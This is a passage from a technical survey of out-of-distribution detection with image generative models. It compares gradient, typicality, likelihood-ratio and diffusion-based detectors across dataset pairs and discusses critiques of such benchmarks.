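With Glow, the gradient score beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs for single images. With diffusion models, it did better on 10 pairs and worse on 10, although its mean was slightly higher. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the method does better with Glow because Glow has more layers (1,353 against 276).

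A researcher who had tested only CIFAR-10 vs SVHN would have reached a different conclusion. On that pair, the two scores are nearly tied with Glow, and typicality is far ahead with diffusion models, at 0.90 against 0.56 for the gradient. On GTSRB vs SVHN, the gradient is far ahead with Glow, at 0.99 against 0.35 for typicality. Both pairs use SVHN as the OOD dataset, so even the choice of ID data can determine which method appears better.

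The table also shows failures that don't appear on the usual pairs. Typicality is meant to detect images whose likelihood is too high, and it does so on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. But on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA and ImageNet32 vs CelebA, it scores well below 0.5 with both kinds of model. The faces in CelebA apparently receive likelihoods closer to the ID average than many ID images do, so a test that measures distance from that average ranks them as more typical. Using batches of five barely improves typicality on these two pairs, but it raises Glow's gradient score on ImageNet32 vs CelebA from 0.30 to 0.85.

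Dauncey and colleagues also obtained poor results for both methods with a VAE that generated poor images, and they infer that detection depends mainly on how well the model has captured its dataset. *Revisiting flow generative models for Out-of-distribution detection* complicates this inference by reporting experiments in which flows that generated better images were not always better at detection. Two other groups had proposed similar gradient scores at about the same time, and Dauncey and colleagues do not claim that theirs performs better. Their table compares one of these gradient scores with one older method.

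### Objections to large collections

Large collections of pairs require a lot of computation. Fourteen datasets and three model families require 42 trained models, and repeating every training run ten times, as Ren and colleagues did for their few pairs, would raise that to 420. Havtorn and colleagues needed about two days on one graphics card to train their simpler hierarchical VAE and a week for the larger one. Some scores are also slow to compute. With 10,000 test images from each dataset, Single-shot Fine-tune would take nearly three months to score all 92 pairs with one model family if it processed the images one after another.

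To test many pairs, researchers simplify other parts of the experiment. Chen and colleagues left out models designed specifically for OOD detection because they lacked the resources to run those models on every pair. Dauncey and colleagues used the likelihood of a single denoising step because computing the full bound took about a minute per image. These shortcuts are reasonable, but they mean a large benchmark often tests a version of a detector that needs less computation than the one its developers would choose.

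The pairs are also far from independent. In a complete set of 182 pairs from 14 datasets, each pair shares a dataset with 49 others. Pairs with the same ID data normally use the same trained model too, so one unlucky training run affects them all. In the diffusion results, for example, the gradient score won all four pairs with CelebA as the ID data and lost all four with SVHN. Counting these as eight separate contests overstates the evidence.

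A standard formula indicates the size of the problem. If the results on $n$ pairs have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for these benchmarks. If it were only 0.1, then 92 pairs would be worth about nine. One could check how far a ranking of detectors depends on single datasets by leaving out each dataset in turn, along with all its pairs, and seeing whether the ranking survives. Adding a fifteenth dataset of a new kind would also help more than adding further pairings of the existing ones, especially as MNIST, KMNIST, notMNIST and Omniglot all show written characters.

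The admission rule can also be criticised for removing the hard cases. Far pairs are more likely to meet its threshold of 0.999, and a near pair such as CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 would probably fail. The mean of 0.976 for Single-shot Fine-tune with PixelCNN is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would detect an unfamiliar breed of dog among familiar ones. Dauncey and colleagues had no such rule, and some of their lowest figures come from ImageNet32 vs CIFAR-10, where no method scored above 0.5 on single images.

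Chen and colleagues could answer that low figures on such a pair are hard to interpret. Dauncey and colleagues themselves say that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet32 images, and they question why earlier papers expected a detector to find one. But the rule excludes pairs whose datasets differ subtly as well as pairs that overlap, and a better detector would be most useful on the subtly different pairs.

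The rule also doesn't exclude pairs that are too easy. A classifier can reach 0.999 by using any difference, including background colour or traces of resizing. Omniglot's white images would easily pass the rule when paired with MNIST, and Havtorn and colleagues found that the plain likelihood already scores 1.000 on that version of the pair.

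## The case that dataset pairs ask the wrong question

If background colour or traces of resizing are enough to tell two datasets apart, an AUROC near 1 may show only that a detector responds to those cues. Ahmed and Courville (2019) object to dataset pairs on these grounds in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. They distinguish semantic changes, which affect what an image shows, from changes in factors such as the camera or file compression. In their view, an object-recognition system should flag a new kind of object but cope with a new camera. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN changes both the objects and the photography, so a high AUROC does not show which change the detector picked up.

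Which changes count as semantic depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. Ahmed and Courville conclude that OOD detection is too vague a goal until someone specifies the task. They also apply this to density models, which researchers usually present without saying what the detector is for.

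### Cues that have little to do with content

Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to CIFAR-10's pixel values in each colour channel and used its likelihood to detect OOD images. This very crude model scores each pixel separately, so it cannot represent shapes. Its average precision was 0.968 on cropped TinyImageNet images, 0.990 on resized ones, 0.998 on resized LSUN and 0.992 on iSUN. When the OOD images came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of training, its average precision was 0.112, barely above the 0.10 expected from a random ranking.

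The crude model failed on one dataset pair, with an average precision of only 0.581 on cropped LSUN images. Ahmed and Courville found that most of these crops had nearly uniform colour and texture, and they suspect that the failure comes from the same variance effect that gives SVHN its high likelihood. A score based only on edge strength reached about 0.875 on the same crops, again without any information about what the images showed.

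Brightness is another such cue. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and varied the brightness of the OOD images from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original. They tested versions of Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio that differed in how they corrupted the background model's training images. One version replaced random pixel values, as in the original method, and another used a Gaussian blur. They compared these with their own score, ROSE, which measures how much the model's weights would need to change to fit the test image. Like the score of Dauncey and colleagues, ROSE uses gradients scaled by an approximate Fisher information matrix. The table gives AUROCs.

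| OOD data | Score | 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ratio, blur | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| SVHN | Ratio, random pixels | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| SVHN | ROSE | 0.809 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.965 |
| CelebA | Ratio, blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| CelebA | Ratio, random pixels | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
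| CelebA | ROSE | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

With blur, the ratio separates dark house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but it ranks bright versions of the same digits as more typical of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own images (AUROC 0.312). This drop is undesirable whether the goal is to detect only unfamiliar content, in which case the AUROC should stay constant, or to catch camera faults as well, in which case it should rise when the brightness becomes unusual.

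On CelebA, the blur version of the ratio is far better on dark faces and the random-pixel version is far better on bright ones, so a researcher comparing them could find either one better by choosing the brightness. ROSE is much more stable, but its AUROC on faces is lowest near the original brightness, which suggests that unusual brightness accounts for part of its success at other brightness levels.

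These results show that a detector can score 0.947 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and still fail when someone turns up the brightness. But they come from VAEs, and the likelihood ratio had already done badly on SVHN when Xiao and colleagues applied it to a VAE. The original detector, built on PixelCNN++, may not react to brightness in the same way.

One reply is that failures on far pairs are still informative. A detector that accepts house numbers as photographs of animals and vehicles is unsafe to rely on, even if a better detector could have used brightness to reject them. Ahmed and Courville partly agree. They allow that dataset pairs might serve as "very preliminary reliability certification" and help diagnose odd behaviour in density models, citing Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments with Glow as an example. But they object to treating success on such pairs as evidence that a detector would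 work in practice.

### What a density leaves out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of *Position*, make a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect model of the ID data. A user wants to know how probable it is that an image $x$ came from another source. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD images, Bayes' rule gives

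$$P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. A generative model trained on ID data estimates only the denominator. Suppose an unusual photograph of a horse and a photograph of a house number have the same density under a model of CIFAR-10. The house number is still far more likely than the horse to have come from another dataset, because datasets of house numbers contain many such images, but the model's density does not reflect this difference.

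Chen and colleagues' comparison of a model of each dataset estimates exactly this ratio, and its near-perfect results support this part of the argument.

Density also depends on how the data is recorded. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates this with the points 0.5 and 2 on a line. Under a standard Gaussian, the density is about 0.352 at the first point and 0.054 at the second. If the region around 0.5 is stretched tenfold, the density there drops to 0.035, so 0.5 now looks more unusual than 2, although the data hasn't changed. Stretching doesn't affect the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, because it divides both densities by the same factor.

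Li and colleagues also use a one-dimensional example to argue that a better density model can be a worse detector. The ID data follows a Gaussian with mean 0, the OOD data follows a Gaussian with mean 2, and the model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean $\mu$. All three have variance 1. Points with low density under the model count as OOD. Setting $\mu = 0$ reproduces the ID distribution and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Setting $\mu = -1$ worsens the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.919. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad and the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921.

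The correct model has a lower AUROC because it also flags points far to the left, and nearly all of those are ID. A model centred far to the left gives higher OOD scores to points further to the right, where the OOD data happens to be, but choosing that model requires knowing the direction in advance. If the OOD data had mean −2 instead, the AUROC would be 0.5 with $\mu = -1$ and 0.079 in the limit $\mu \to -\infty$, while the correct model would still score 0.855. The example proves that fitting the density and detecting OOD data are different goals, but it gives someone without OOD data no reason to prefer a badly fitted model.

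Järve and colleagues partly defend the likelihood. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking images by $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ gives the highest possible true positive rate at every false positive rate. If the OOD data is uniform, meaning $p_{\text{out}}$ has the same value $c$ everywhere the ID data can occur, the ratio becomes $c/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Ranking by low ID density is then the same as ranking by the ratio, so the likelihood achieves the best possible AUROC.

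This assumption is very restrictive for raw images. A uniform distribution over pixel values produces pure noise, which already had very low likelihood in the first Glow experiments. Images of house numbers and faces occupy tiny regions of pixel space, and the theorem does not cover them. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation of the data can always make the OOD distribution uniform, but leave this for future work. Finding one would seem to require knowing something about the OOD data.

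### Do better models make better detectors?

To look for the same conflict in trained networks, Li and colleagues trained RealNVP models of various sizes on CelebA and compared each model's likelihood on held-out faces with its AUROC on CelebA vs CIFAR-10. The models that fitted faces worst were poor detectors. But beyond a certain point, models that fitted faces better had lower AUROCs, so choosing the model with the best likelihood would not have given the best detector.

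They also tested the diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, using its denoising loss as the score. It detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on Describable Textures, a collection of close-up patterns such as stripes. When the researchers added noise to these textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. As Javid and colleagues had warned, an image can be easy to denoise without being ID.

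Li and colleagues argue that testing for typicality does not fully solve the problem, because someone has to choose which property should be typical. Samples from a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions typically lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so a test of distance rejects the centre itself. A test of the average coordinate accepts it, because a sample's coordinates normally average close to 0. Both results are reversed for a point with every coordinate equal to 1. It lies exactly $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, but its average is 1, and with 3,072 dimensions the average should rarely be more than about 0.04 from 0.

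A broader test could reject both the all-zeros point and the all-ones point. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow to map images to noise and tests whether the result fits the expected Gaussian distribution. Neither point has coordinates distributed like Gaussian noise. But a test that ignores the order of the coordinates will accept a typical sample with its coordinates sorted from lowest to highest, so what can be detected still depends on the choice of test.

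Li and colleagues give another example in which an accurate density is unhelpful. Suppose the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign each dog breed a hundredth of the probability it assigns each cat breed, so dogs will look more OOD than cats. If the user wants to detect other species, this difference is irrelevant, and modeling only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better. The training images alone don't determine whether a new breed should count as familiar.

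### Holding out classes

A test can specify what counts as familiar by treating some classes within a dataset as OOD. Ahmed and Courville recommend training on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, measuring how well the detector finds images of the tenth, and repeating this with each class left out in turn. The camera, image format and collection method are then roughly the same for familiar and OOD images. To test finer distinctions, they propose five groups of ImageNet classes, such as types of spider and breeds of hound.

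They tested two scores that use a trained classifier: ODIN and the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. The table gives average precision, with the held-out class as positive.

| Images | Held out | Random ranking | Label probability | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 classes | 0.100 | 0.349 | 0.366 |
| STL-10, larger photographs | 1 of 10 classes | 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.223 |
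| Hounds | 1 of 12 breeds | 0.083 | 0.239 | 0.259 |
| Cars | 1 of 10 types | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Snakes | 1 of 9 types | 0.111 | 0.186 | 0.192 |
| Spiders | 1 of 6 types | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| Fungi | 1 of 6 types | 0.167 | 0.426 | 0.446 |

The CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled about 96% of images from the known classes correctly, so weak classification cannot explain the low scores. Results varied greatly by class. Scoring images by label probability gave an average precision of 0.491 for deer but 0.141 for automobiles, perhaps because the remaining classes include trucks. Training the classifiers to recognise rotations as well as objects raised the average on CIFAR-10 from 0.349 to 0.402, which suggests that the task is difficult but that progress is possible.

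Holding out classes reduces the influence of irrelevant cues but doesn't remove it. Ahmed and Courville point out that photos of ringneck snakes usually show them in someone's hands, and photos of race cars usually show them on tracks. A detector could respond to the hand or the track instead of the new animal or vehicle. They hold out each class in turn because a single fixed split might happen to favour a detector that relies on one of these cues.

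Apart from the crude pixel model, all of these detectors use classifiers. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) test a generative model. For their "adjacent" test, they hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD data and train on the rest, repeating this with three different splits. The datasets contain photographs of faces with seven expressions, of 196 car models, and of 101 kinds of food. The same person may appear in both the ID and OOD data with different expressions, so the two sets overlap much more than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do.

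The generative detector hides squares of an image in a checkerboard pattern, uses a diffusion model to generate ten reconstructions, and measures how far they are from the original. The two distance measures are squared pixel error and LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features. The table compares the detector's AUROCs with those of a classifier trained with labels and of SimCLR, which learns features without labels by matching altered copies of the same image.

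| Detector | Uses labels | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label probability | yes | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | no | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | no | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| Diffusion, squared error | no | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.525 |

The diffusion detector hardly does better than chance on any of the three datasets. The labelled classifier does better, so labels help with this task, but it is still far from reliable. When it accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts between 81% and 89% of OOD images.

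Yang and colleagues explain the results with a theorem about what they call label blindness. Suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task depends only on $x_1$, and the label depends only on $x_2$. If a network keeps only the information it needs for its training task, its representation $z$ contains no information about $x_2$:

$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. No score computed from $z$ can then detect a new label. For instance, suppose a network's training task requires only a person's identity, and identity is independent of expression. The network's features would not help to detect a new expression. Choosing which expressions appear in the training data would not help either, because that choice provides no information about identity.

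The theorem assumes a network that discards all the information it does not need. A flow discards nothing, because its layers are invertible, so its output still contains the information about expression. A flow may still fail in practice, because variation in hair, lighting and background can easily affect a single number such as the likelihood much more than expression does. Yang and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, but they include only one generative detector and no likelihood scores.

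They also describe uses for which unlabelled detectors may be adequate. A system that only has to detect that some disease is present can safely treat a new disease like the known ones. A collection of Second World War aircraft can be practically complete because nobody is designing new ones, whereas a collection of diseases made today cannot include those that appear later, and their images may closely resemble the existing ones. Dataset pairs may be a reasonable test where the OOD images will clearly differ from the training data.

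### Computing the likelihood from features

Another response is to keep the likelihood but stop computing it from pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, pass each image through a pretrained network, called an encoder, which turns it into a list of features. They then train a diffusion model on the features of ID images. Running the diffusion process as a continuous flow from the features $z(0)$ to noise $z(1)$ gives the log-likelihood:

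$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f_\theta(z(t), t)\, dt$$

This is a continuous version of the formula for flows. The first term is the log-density of the noise, and the integral adds up how much the learned flow $f_\theta$ expands or contracts the space along the way. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, a diffusion model trained on pixels still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. When Ding and colleagues used features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of pixels, CIFAR-10 had the higher likelihood.

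They also tested the method with ImageNet as the ID data and four OOD datasets. The table gives the mean AUROC for several encoders, along with the result of a simpler score, the distance to the nearest training images in feature space (KNN).

| Encoder | Encoder trained with labels | Likelihood | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | no | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | no | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | no | 0.932 | 0.931 |
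| BiT | yes | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| ViT | yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |

With the ViT encoder, a version of the model that also uses class labels reached 0.964, slightly above the best established detector at 0.962. The likelihood can therefore be competitive, but the choice of encoder matters much more than the choice between likelihood and KNN. With MAE, the likelihood scores 0.414 on ImageNet vs iNaturalist, which means it tends to be higher for iNaturalist images than for ImageNet images. The ViT and BiT encoders also learned from labels in ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the one used as ID data, so their results don't show what a detector could learn from unlabelled ID images alone.

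Ding and colleagues' medical test comes closer to what critics of dataset pairs want. The ID data consists of microscope images of tissue without tumours, and the OOD data consists of images from the same collection that contain tumours. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained without labels on tissue images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Unlabelled training can evidently capture a medically important difference if it uses suitable images, though someone still had to select the tumour-free images for this test.

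Järve and colleagues obtained mixed results with a similar method. They trained diffusion models on features from ResNet-18 classifiers and scored the features in two ways, by their full likelihood and by only the density of the noise to which the flow maps them. Each cell in the table gives the mean AUROC for the full likelihood, then for the noise density.

| ID data | Near OOD datasets | Far OOD datasets |
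|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.894 | 0.917 / 0.925 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.759 | 0.794 / 0.781 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.591 | 0.638 / 0.711 |

On CIFAR-10, these scores are close to those of the best detectors in the comparison, which reached 0.906 on near datasets and 0.935 on far ones. On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the full likelihood was barely better than chance on near datasets, while the best competing detector reached 0.837. The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small to represent 200 classes. A simple Gaussian fitted to the same features scored higher, at 0.709, so the features contained useful information that the diffusion model did not capture.

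These studies also give conflicting evidence on whether a better fit improves detection. With DINOv2 features, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models with higher likelihoods on held-out ID images were better detectors. Li and colleagues found the reverse. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a fixed one. As the fit worsened, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, rose steadily. The two experiments used different encoders, density models and OOD data, so either result may be specific to its setting.

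Even a perfect density model cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. Li and colleagues show this with a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. A Mahalanobis detector using these features had an AUROC of only 0.537 on dogs.

To estimate how much of a detector's error has this cause, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled features from both the ID and the OOD data. They tested it on held-out features and treated one minus its AUROC as irreducible error. On ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 0.05 for the largest encoder they tested, a version of DINOv2. Much of the gap between the oracle and real detectors came from irrelevant features. When they used OOD data to choose the most useful directions in feature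 space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average across four smaller encoders. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset often made detection worse on another, so a user without OOD data could not choose them reliably.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might separate features that it cannot. The error also depends on a particular encoder's features rather than on the images themselves. Li and colleagues' oracle has to use features that an encoder learned for another purpose, while Chen and colleagues' admission rule uses a classifier trained on the images of both datasets, which can learn whatever features that pair requires.

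## Does success on familiar pairs carry over?

Li and colleagues found that the feature directions they chose for one OOD dataset often made detection worse on another. The same thing could happen on a larger scale if many groups develop detectors against the same few pairs. Detectors built on diffusion models can be used to check this. Several groups have developed them since 2023, when the failure of likelihoods on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was already well known, and other researchers have run them on a larger common set of pairs.

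### Nine pairs and twelve

The usual benchmark for these detectors has nine pairs. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA are each the ID data in three pairs, where the OOD data is one of the other two or CIFAR-100. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) use these pairs in *GEPC* because DiffPath and SCOPED, the two earlier detectors they most want to compare with, were tested on them. All images are 32×32 pixels.

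A twelve-pair version adds CIFAR-100 as ID data against the other three datasets. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues reported results on it in *EigenScore* (2025), and Javid and colleagues followed their protocol a year later. In the later results, no detector averages above 0.70 on the three added pairs, and each of the seven diffusion detectors described below does worse with CIFAR-100 as ID data than with any other dataset. The nine-pair benchmark therefore leaves out the hardest ID dataset of the four.

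The two versions also tend to use different networks. In Rouzoumka and colleagues' nine-pair table, every diffusion detector computes its OOD score from a single network trained on CelebA. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, its images are used only to establish which outputs are typical of ID data. In the twelve-pair table, EigenScore and DUO use a separate network for each ID dataset, while DiffPath still uses one trained on CelebA.

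### What the detectors measure

DDPM-OOD and LMD, both from 2023, test how well a diffusion model can restore a damaged image. DDPM-OOD adds noise at many levels, lets the network remove it step by step, and compares each result with the original. LMD hides part of the image and has the network fill it in, much like the detector that Yang and colleagues tried on faces, cars and food. Both rely on the network restoring ID images more accurately than OOD images.

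DiffPath (2024) uses a diffusion model to turn each image into noise along a deterministic path, and measures how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. It flags images whose paths differ from those of ID images. The network doesn't need to have been trained on the ID data, so the same network can be used for every pair.

SCOPED uses a ratio that its developers, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), explain in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. Let $g(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$ be the gradient of the log-density, which a diffusion model learns to estimate. Then

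$$T(x) = \frac{\|g(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla_x g(x))}$$

The numerator measures how steep the log-density is at $x$, and the denominator measures how strongly it curves downwards. For a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, $g(x) = -x$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(x) = \|x\|^2/d$. This is close to 1 for a typical sample and 0 at the centre. SCOPED is therefore related to the typicality test, but it uses the shape of the density around the image instead of the density itself. The ratio may not be near 1 for real images, so the detector learns the usual range from ID images.

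GEPC, the detector of Rouzoumka and colleagues, tests whether the network treats an image consistently when someone turns it. It adds noise to the image, then flips it, rotates it or shifts it by one pixel. It runs the network on the result, undoes the change, and compares the output with the output for the unchanged image. If $P_g$ is the transformation, the difference is

$$R(x_t) = \left\|P_g^{-1}\, g(P_g x_t) - g(x_t)\right\|^2$$

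where $x_t$ is the noisy image. Training should make the two outputs agree for ID images, if the ID data looks much the same after such changes. It puts little constraint on the outputs for other images, so the difference should grow.

EigenScore asks how many different clean images could lie behind a noisy one. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $D$ is the ideal denoiser, the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one is

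$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma^2\, \nabla D(x_t)$$

so one can estimate it by changing the noisy image slightly and seeing how much the denoised version moves. The OOD score adds up the largest few eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions. Shoushtari and colleagues expect a network to be less certain about images unlike its training data.

DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, combines two signals. One is the plain denoising error. For the other, which they call sensitivity, it changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. After putting both on a common scale with ID images, it takes a weighted average:

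$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x)$$

Here $z_R$ is the standardised denoising error, $z_J$ the standardised sensitivity, and $\gamma$ a weight between 0 and 1. These detectors run at very different speeds. On one graphics card, LMD took 191 seconds per image and EigenScore 9.5 seconds, while DiffPath, GEPC and DUO each took less than 0.3 seconds.

### Results on twelve pairs

The table gives the AUROCs that Javid and colleagues published in November 2026.

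| ID vs OOD | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | SCOPED | GEPC | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.582 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
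| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.821 | 0.563 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.582 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.800 | 0.866 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
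| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Mean | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the highest mean by a clear margin and is best or tied for best on eight of the twelve pairs. EigenScore has the second-highest mean. On each of the other four pairs, a different detector is ahead of DUO. The largest gap is on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, where DUO scores 0.544 and DiffPath 0.887. With 500 images on each side, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.018, so DUO is only slightly better than chance at telling faces from the varied photographs of CIFAR-100. EigenScore scores below 0.5 on the same pair, although Shoushtari and colleagues originally reported 0.700.

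DiffPath separates CelebA from both CIFAR datasets with an AUROC of 1.000. On SVHN vs CelebA it scores 0.328, which means it usually ranks faces as more typical of SVHN than SVHN's own house numbers. On CelebA vs SVHN it scores 0.964. The low score may be due to the experimental set-up, since Rouzoumka and colleagues list 0.979 for DiffPath on SVHN vs CelebA.

All seven detectors also do better with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set than with the two swapped. EigenScore drops from 0.880 to 0.642 after the swap, and four of the others fall below 0.5. A plausible reason is that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. A network trained on it learns from a much wider range of photographs, so an animal or vehicle from CIFAR-10 differs little from its training data.

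These figures allow a rough test of whether success on the most famous pair predicts success elsewhere. Rank the seven detectors on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, rank them again on another pair, and compute Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n = 7$ and $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. For CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, the correlation is 0.82, and for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 it is 0.79. It is positive for nine of the eleven other pairs, though only 0.13 for two of them. For CIFAR-10 vs CelebA it is −0.43, and for CIFAR-100 vs CelebA −0.64. DiffPath and SCOPED are the two weakest detectors on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and the two strongest on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA.

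Seven detectors are too few for precise correlations, and some of the ranks depend on differences well within the sampling error. Still, the pattern makes sense. A good result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN seems to carry over when similar photographs replace only the ID data, but not when faces replace only the house numbers.

### How easy images invert a pair

Javid and colleagues offer an explanation of why the OOD dataset has so much influence, at least for detectors based on denoising error. Let $p$ be the ID distribution and $q$ the OOD distribution, and fix one noise level. Let $D_p$ be the best possible denoiser for ID images, meaning the one with the lowest average squared error, and $D_q$ the best possible one for OOD images. The detector has only $D_p$. It works on average if $D_p$ makes larger errors on OOD images than on ID images, so the quantity of interest is the gap between those two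 errors:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_p\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p\|^2}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_q\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q - D_p\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

To derive the formula, we write the error of $D_p$ on an OOD image as $(x - D_q) + (D_q - D_p)$ and square it. The best denoiser returns the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so $x - D_q$ averages to zero for any given noisy image. The cross term therefore averages to zero, leaving only the two squared terms. We then subtract the error on ID images.

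The mismatch term is a squared difference, so it can't be negative. It measures how far the ID denoiser's outputs are from the right ones for this kind of image, which is what a detector should measure. The difference in difficulty can be positive or negative. It compares how hard each dataset is to denoise for a network made for that dataset, which has nothing to do with whether the images are familiar. If the OOD images are much easier to denoise, this term is negative and can outweigh the mismatch.

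A single-pixel example shows this exactly. Suppose two datasets have Gaussian pixel values with mean 0, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1, and the noise has variance 4. The best denoiser for a dataset with variance $v$ multiplies the noisy value by $v/(v+4)$, which is 0.5 for the first dataset and 0.2 for the second.

| | Wide vs narrow | Narrow vs wide |
|---|---|---|
| ID denoiser's error on ID data | 2.00 | 0.80 |
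| OOD denoiser's error on OOD data | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Difference in difficulty | −1.20 | +1.20 |
| Mismatch | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| ID denoiser's error on OOD data | 1.25 | 2.72 |
| Gap | −0.75 | +1.92 |
| AUROC | 0.30 | 0.70 |

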